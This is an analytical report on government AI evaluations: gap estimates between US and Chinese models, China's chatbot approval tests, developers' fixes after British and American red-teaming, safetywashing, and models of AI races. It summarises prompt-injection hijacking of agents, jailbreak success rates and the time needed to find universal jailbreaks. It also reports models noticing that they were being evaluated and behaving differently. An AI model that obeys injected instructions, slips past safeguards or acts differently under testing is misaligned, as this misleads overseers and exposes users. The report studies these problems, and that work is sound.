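If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer finds the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. CAISI's record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. CAISI gave equal weight to the five fields, and to the benchmarks within each field.

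CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by 10. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 has 460 points more than V4, so on any given task its odds are about 14 times as good:

Odds ratio = 10^(460/400) = 14.1

On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14.1 to 1:

Chance of success = 14.1 / (14.1 + 1) = 93%

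The difference is smaller on tasks that are very easy for both models, or very hard for both. Here is what the formula gives for three tasks:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 14% | 43% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Average | 50% | 63% | 79% |

Multiplying the odds by 14 therefore raises the average on this small test from 50% to 79%, an increase close to the actual gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

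### Where the eight months come from

To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date. V4 scored 800 points, about the same as GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months before DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. CAISI also drew a straight trend line through each country's leading models and found that the American line tends to run about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

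Chance variation in the scores hardly affects this figure. American models rose from roughly 800 points to 1260 in those eight months, or about 58 points a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests matters much more. V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests and came within two points of it on both science tests. If CAISI had used only the mathematics and science tests, it would have matched V4 with a model only two months older. But V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on three other tests: ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles; PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language; and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges.

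Those three tests also carry a lot of weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning each have only one test in the table, and PortBench is one of two in software. If CAISI had used only these nine tests, the three on which V4 did worst would have determined half of its score:

1/5 + 1/5 + (1/2 × 1/5) = 1/2

The older benchmarks change the exact share, but someone who thinks mathematics is a better guide to general ability than abstract puzzles could still calculate a shorter lag from the same data.

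V4's hacking score is also less certain than the others, because CAISI estimated part of it. V4 attempted only some of the 285 challenges, and CAISI used item response theory to estimate how it would have done on the rest. With this method, CAISI can use other models' results to work out how difficult each missing challenge is, and from that estimate V4's chance of solving it. If those chances were 60%, 30%, 20% and 10% on four missing challenges, V4 would get credit for 1.2 of them. The estimate is good only if V4 finds the same challenges hard as other models do, so it would be poor if V4 has unusual strengths.

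The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. Under the formula, Opus 4.6 should beat V4 on any set of tasks, but V4 scored higher on four of the nine tests. CAISI said it chose this version of the theory because it is simple and predicts results well. The four differences are small enough that the formula may still be a good summary. But the "eight months" figure is an average over fields where V4 was level with recent American models and fields where it was far behind.

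### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025, as the administration's AI Action Plan had directed. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks but didn't express the gap in months. Commerce Secretary Lutnick summed up the findings: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

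Scores in CAISI's next evaluation show that Lutnick's summary was right about some skills and wrong about others. On a hacking test called Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three Chinese models, solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89.0%.

Lutnick's claims about security had more support. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as handling email) by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working with. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

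In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. That fit its result on Cybench, where it also scored 40%, but on another hacking test, CVE-Bench, it scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%. It also beat GPT-5 in one mathematics contest, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI again did not say how many months behind the model was.

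The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 introduced the estimate of an eight-month lag and reversed an earlier finding about cost. In September 2025, CAISI had found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best model for 35% less on average. But V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

The next model in the series came from Z.ai, another Beijing company. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI scored hacking separately and matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

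CAISI changed its tests between the two estimates, so the drop from eight months to six may not reflect rapid catching up. It removed ARC-AGI-2, where V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most, and added a new hacking benchmark, ExploitBench. On PortBench, which stayed the same, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI responded that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

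CAISI tested the hacking ability of the strongest American models with their outer layer of safety filters switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public gets these models with the filters on. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. The practical gap between the American models and GLM-5.2 was therefore smaller than the measured one for a criminal without special access.

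Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing its weights. The company acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On September 17, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In July, CAISI and UK AISI had jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

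*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3, and had given it only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

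In a joint report in November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP cited both assessments and wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The committees used a CAISI evaluation to show that a Chinese model was dangerously strong, whereas Lutnick had used one in 2025 to show that DeepSeek was weak. Both concluded that Americans should avoid relying on Chinese AI.

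### Are CAISI's tests fair to Chinese models?

An agency whose duties include helping American companies could choose tests that favor their models. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It contrasts this with DeepSeek's technical report, in which V4 appears about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months older. DeepSeek chose which results to include, and its report does not include the tests on which CAISI found V4 far behind.

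PortBench and the part of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used aren't public, so V4's low scores on them might mean that contamination had inflated its results on public tests. But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored about the same as V4 on both the public software test (73% to V4's 74%) and PortBench (41% to V4's 44%). PortBench may instead be a harder test that separates the best models from the rest, whichever country they come from.

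CAISI's commitment kept it from dropping tests on which V4 did well. But the commitment doesn't show that the original selection was neutral, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench to judge for themselves. CAISI has also replaced tests between reports without explaining why.

A tester can also make a model look weak by running it badly. To guard against this, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. These checks are reassuring for tests in which a model answers a question, but less so for PortBench or the hacking challenges, where a model works through many steps with software tools and has more opportunities to fail for trivial reasons.

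Japan's AI Safety Institute had this problem with ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns up to 16 points for turning each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and the older GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

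The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not have earned any points for them. The institute changed three settings, including whether the model got its own earlier reasoning back at each step, and tested both models again:

| | First run | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 |

Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which the institute included for comparison, scored 5.22. So the model being evaluated was either far behind its predecessor or well ahead of a leading American model, depending on three settings. The institute couldn't tell which setting had made the difference.

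Z.ai reported about 8.70 for GLM-5.3, and CAISI about 9.8. 日本時事新聞 explains that CAISI gave the model three tries at each task and kept the best, while the Japanese institute gave it one. Extra tries can raise a score considerably. A model with a 40% chance of success on a single try has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.78

The two governments' results for GLM-5.2 almost agree. The Japanese institute's revised score of 3.37 is 21.0% of the maximum, and CAISI had reported 21.4%. This agreement is good evidence that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 properly on at least one of the complicated tests.

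CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese companies. Besides V4's low cost, it reported that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 and that the model seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. An agency that only wanted to make Chinese AI look bad would probably have left these findings out, though they don't prove that its choice of tests was neutral.

### Why other estimates differ

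British testers reached a similar result for hacking using their own tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed ones American, so in practice the study also compared the two countries. UK AISI measures the lag for a different reason, which is to learn how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best.

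GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. CAISI found the same match, which gives a lag of four months. V4 was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

UK AISI also gave the models a simulated company network to attack, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even at its release. UK AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

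UK AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that this estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. A four-month lag shows only when American models were at GLM-5.2's level, not how far they have advanced since.

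Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so that gap would put it level with the best closed models of January or February 2026, around when Opus 4.6 was released. But CAISI and UK AISI had already rated the weaker GLM-5.2 as comparable to Opus 4.6, and the House committees put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. The choice of hacking tests could explain much of this disagreement. ExploitBench measures one skill, building attacks on one piece of software, and a model can improve greatly at that without improving as much on a broader index.

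Estimates of overall ability varied even more. In July, after new releases by Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. Two months later, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months.

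*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record", down from 9% in May. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research firm. The article also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which had measured a gap of 2.7% in March, so the two organizations must have measured different things.

A percentage can't be converted into months without knowing which scores it compares and how quickly they rise. On GPQA-Diamond, V4's 90% is only 6% below GPT-5.5's 96%, because both models are close to the maximum. But V4 gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and GPT-5.5 gets only 4 wrong. On a scale with no natural zero, a percentage means even less. V4's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the odds of success would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to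 20%:

(1260 − 800) / 1260 = 37%

(2260 − 1800) / 2260 = 20%

China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimated that China was two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state think tank, told the newspaper that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and the use of tools. That fits CAISI's results for V4 quite well. The table shows how widely the estimates range:

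| Source | What it compares | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's tests, as CAISI interpreted them | V4, on benchmarks DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
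| Volz and Metz, September 2026 | Experts' view of leading models | Around 6 months |
| Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | His own judgment | 2 to 3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Performance of top models | Around 3% |

Private rankings don't resolve the disagreement, because they use a different mix of tests. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the model 60 points on an index of nine tests. Only one of them, GPQA-Diamond, is also among the nine CAISI used for V4. Z.ai, the model's developer, has a financial reason to do well on such an index because a high score directly affects its share price, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026).

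### Release dates

All the estimates in months depend on when companies release their models, and Interconnects argues that this makes Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, partly for safety testing. Chinese developers can use that time to keep improving their scores.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, tests it for three months and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in August and releases it within days. The lag is four months by release date, but the Chinese company reached that level seven months after the American one. Interconnects can only guess how much release dates understate the lag, because it doesn't have the companies' internal schedules.

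Restricted models make the dates harder to interpret. The chart in CAISI's May report covered only publicly released models, but its July report included scores for Mythos Preview, which most people couldn't use. A bank that wants to know when criminals will have a certain hacking ability needs the release date of an open-weight model with that ability. The date a model was completed would be more useful to a government trying to learn which country's laboratories are ahead, but companies seldom publish it.

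## Have governments' safety tests changed what developers build?

Developers have fixed weaknesses that government testers found in the protections around particular AI systems. In China, companies must test a public chatbot's answers before launch and meet set pass marks. There is much less evidence that governments have steered safety across the industry as DARPA once steered speech recognition.

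### China's test for public chatbots

Two documents set the rules. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and took effect in November 2025. Companies that have to pass the test helped draft both documents. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei worked on each, and DeepSeek joined them for the second.

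A company must build three banks of questions, add new questions at least once a month, and test its model on random samples.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it covers | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | All 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 17 political, social and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
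| Questions the model should answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", and topics such as gender and health | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot can pass with 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions. The questions are meant to provoke unsafe answers, so its failure rate in ordinary conversation should be much lower.

The third bank stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. TC260 also told companies to guide their models toward "positive" content. The test thus pushes companies to shape what their chatbots say about politics as well as what they decline to discuss.

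An answer counts as safe if it contains none of the 31 risks. Eight of them fall under "socialist core values" and include subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offenses such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Every unsafe answer lowers the pass rate equally, whether it harms China's image or promotes terrorism.

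TC260-003 also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or be used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no scored test for these dangers, and the national standard omits the chapter containing this warning.

The rules also cover training data. A company may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". When people check a random sample of at least 4,000 training items, at least 96% must be acceptable. Since a company can't launch its service without approval, these rules have very probably changed Chinese products.

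The size of the effect is harder to measure. Chinese companies already had to follow rules about online content, and TC260 took its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from those rules. To isolate the test's effect, researchers could compare a company's models from before and after the approval system began in August 2023. They could also compare a company's chatbot in China with its product abroad. CSET, which translated both documents, is unsure whether China can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

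A pass may also overstate how well a model handles new questions. The national standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Suppose a model answers 80% of new questions acceptably and, after this training, all of the questions it has already seen. If half of the final sample comes from the questions it has seen, it will just pass:

(0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 80%) = 90%

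This is contamination with official encouragement, although the monthly updates and the regulator's own tests should limit it.

### What developers fixed after British and American tests

The clearest American case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two security flaws in the agent in July 2025. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

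UK AISI's work with OpenAI was longer and broader. In May 2025 the institute began testing protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the protections, and the institute tried again. The teams met roughly once a week, and the institute's findings led to more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the programs that screen conversations. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the protections had become substantially stronger.

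Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two institutes jointly. Most of its examples are repairs or improvements to detection, but one finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because the weakness extended beyond a single attack. This is the closest documented case of a government test changing how a developer builds.

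The companies chose what to disclose and published their accounts on September 12, 2025. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, dated the next day, refers readers to those accounts. The three statements are therefore closer to a joint announcement than to independent confirmation. The repairs are still easy to believe, since neither company had much reason to invent flaws in its own products.

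Other testers might have found the same flaws. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its tests led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in other campaigns. Governments contributed national security expertise, and the companies gave them unusually deep access, including to unfinished protections and to models without the usual restrictions. This access is voluntary, and companies can withdraw it.

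These tests also spread knowledge less widely than DARPA's shared speech tests did, because UK AISI and CAISI give detailed findings to one developer at a time. A rival can read the public summaries, but they leave out much of what it would need to find and fix the same weakness in its own models.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI measures a system's protections partly by how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets the system to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's.

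Computer Weekly described this as an improvement "across multiple model generations", but the comparison covers only two systems. UK AISI doesn't name them, so they may come from different companies, one of which may have cared more about preventing biological misuse. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Progress was much slower outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that testers needed about five hours to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to defeat those against other kinds of harm. It attributes the difference to companies' investment in a few categories. UK AISI likewise found that the strength of protections depended mostly on the effort developers put into them. Government attention to biological weapons may have encouraged that investment, but the companies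 had also adopted their own policies on biological misuse.

In spring 2026 UK AISI tested the protections meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. The testers took six hours to find a way around the protections that worked for every malicious request they tried, according to The Decoder. The test led OpenAI to update the protections several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

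The hours an expert needs to break a system's protections may also become a less useful measure of their strength. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, protections that take an expert a full day to break may take them much less time.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

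A government can use a benchmark to steer safety work only if developers can't raise their scores just by building more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined failed this requirement.

They first combined each model's results on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score. They then ranked up to 26 chat models by this score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two orders agreed. The measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models finish in the same order on both lists, except that the top two trade places. Each of those two is one place off, so the correlation is:

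1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.90, or 90%

The table shows some of the results. On every test, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
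| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attacks on safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS scores correlate more strongly with general capability than capability tests do with one another (67.5% on average). A company can raise its score by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's designers had included that part only for comparison.

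The choice of formula can cause the same problem. A well-calibrated model knows how likely it is to be right, so it should be right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model is right with probability p and always states confidence c, its expected score has two parts:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

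Only the first part measures calibration. The second gets smaller as accuracy rises above 50%. Compare an honest model that is right 60% of the time with an overconfident one that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain:

Honest: (0.6 − 0.6)² + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.24

Overconfident: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.10

An overconfident model can get a better Brier score than a well-calibrated one if it answers more questions correctly, because the score combines accuracy with calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the full Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure based only on calibration had a correlation of 20.1%. A government could avoid rewarding capability by publishing only the calibration measure.

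A government gains less by testing for a safety property that improves with capability, because developers will probably improve it anyway. The property may still be important. A low correlation with capability doesn't by itself make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

Studies of newer models mostly support the finding that more capable models aren't automatically more resistant to misuse. UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safe behavior and general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) expanded an earlier set of 21 models to 40, and the correlation between capability and its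 misalignment measure weakened from −0.45 to −0.16, though the new margin of error included the earlier figure. These three results don't show whether knowledge tests such as TruthfulQA still track capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* also gives an example of success on a known test that didn't carry over to reworded requests. On one jailbreak test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish among them. When the researchers averaged the scores over three published templates for rewording requests, no model had a perfect score. A government that used only the original test would have given half the models a perfect score for protections that could still fail.

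Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. No model stated that intention, but in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. If a model refuses harmful requests more reliably when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use.

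### Pass marks and rankings

China uses pass marks, so a company that has passed has little reason to improve further, though it must maintain the standard when it updates its model. It needs a small margin above the pass mark because the test uses a random sample. On 1,000 questions, a model with a true rate of exactly 90% would fail almost half the time, while one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 99% of the time. Improving from 92% to 99% gains the company nothing from the regulator.

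A ranking always gives companies a reason to improve. Suppose the safeguards of four companies stop 70%, 91%, 94% and 97% of attacks. With a pass mark of 90%, only the company at 70% has to improve. If a government publishes the ranking, the companies at 91% and 94% can each gain a place and the leader can lose one. But the company at 70% may decide that it can't catch up and keep selling its product in last place, which an enforced pass mark would prevent. A ranking is also a weak incentive if customers don't care about the result. After NIST published face recognition errors by demographic group, some vendors narrowed the gaps and others didn't.

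This is an argument about incentives rather than a finding, because China's pass marks and the existing safety rankings cover different risks and companies. Nonprofits have published most of the rankings. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, ranks leading models on six tests of high-risk behavior, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies, concluded that their commitment to safety still lagged far behind their capability ambitions. Public grades had evidently not closed that gap, though it might have been wider without them.

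A tester can also combine a ranking with a minimum standard, as FAR.AI did in July 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat their protections reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The protections of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300, and Grok's weakest area for $24. The minimum standard for safeguards gives the weakest developers a definite target, and the others have a reason to exceed it because they are ranked.

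Neither the British nor the American government publishes a ranking of developers' safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI would have to agree on a procedure before they could produce a joint one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the British and American tests aren't standardized, according to Raconteur. Without a common procedure, the same product could pass in one country and fail in the other.

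## Does publishing scores speed up a race?

Publishing scores may speed up a race if it shows rivals that they are almost level, or slow it down if it shows that they are far apart or that one of them has been exaggerating. Support for both claims comes mainly from mathematical models and the Cold War, and there is little evidence from AI. In the best-documented AI cases, developers changed a release date or a safety measure because of their own tests or private findings from government testers, not because of a published government score.

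### A contest that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known argument that information makes a race more dangerous. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

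A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ, the chance that its less careful project succeeds. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's project succeeds with probability s. The second team therefore gains by cutting its safety and overtaking the leader if:

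s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e, and it has no reason to go any lower. Since safety can't exceed 1:

Leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

If e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, a safety level of 0.5 would let its rival win with a level just under 0.3, giving the rival almost a 30% chance of success instead of none. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, because the rival would need a negative level to overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

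| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A small lead is dangerous because the leader can't be careful without risking it. If the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions, even if each would only slightly mind losing to the other.

### Why knowing more can be worse

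Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than recklessness, since a team can gain at most 1 point by abandoning safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| e | µ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
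|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state because a team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has little reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now test their own systems constantly, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns.

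The third row shows why public knowledge can be worse than private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability cuts its safety if that capability is below 2. The winner will be such a team only if both teams are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety whenever its lead is less than 1, and that happens 44% of the time:

Both teams below 2 = (2/4)² = 25%

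Lead smaller than 1 = 1 − (3/4)² = 44%

Two strong teams can be as closely matched as two weak ones. If neither knows how strong the other is, both are careful because each expects to win, but once they learn how close they are, they cut corners.

In the fourth row, where teams mind losing less and skill matters less, public knowledge is instead the safer of the two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more in such cases and less in others, though they warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build. The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams. With e = 1, µ = 4 and public capabilities, it rises from 23% with two teams to 45% with five.

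These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin, and the other teams get nothing. In the AI industry, a company that finishes second can still sell its product. Capabilities in the model are also fixed, so a team that learns it is behind can cut back on safety but can't hire more people or buy more computers. The model also has no regulators or customers who punish a careless team.

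Published scores also provide different information from what the teams have in this model. A benchmark measures a finished AI system, while "capability" here means a team's ability to build the next one. If two companies' public products score equally, one company may still be far ahead in what it has not yet released.

### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They consider two states developing a dangerous military technology, and let the weaker one win by luck some of the time. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead after subtracting safety, and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

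Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

If m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the certain victory that Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Suppose two equally capable states both start with complete safety, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. Each wins half the time, so its chance of a successful project is 50%. One of them now considers lowering its safety to 0.8, which gives it a lead of 0.2:

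| Decisiveness (m) | Its chance of winning | Its chance of winning without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.55 × 0.8 = 44% |
| 6 | 77% | 0.77 × 0.8 = 61% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.98 × 0.8 = 79% |

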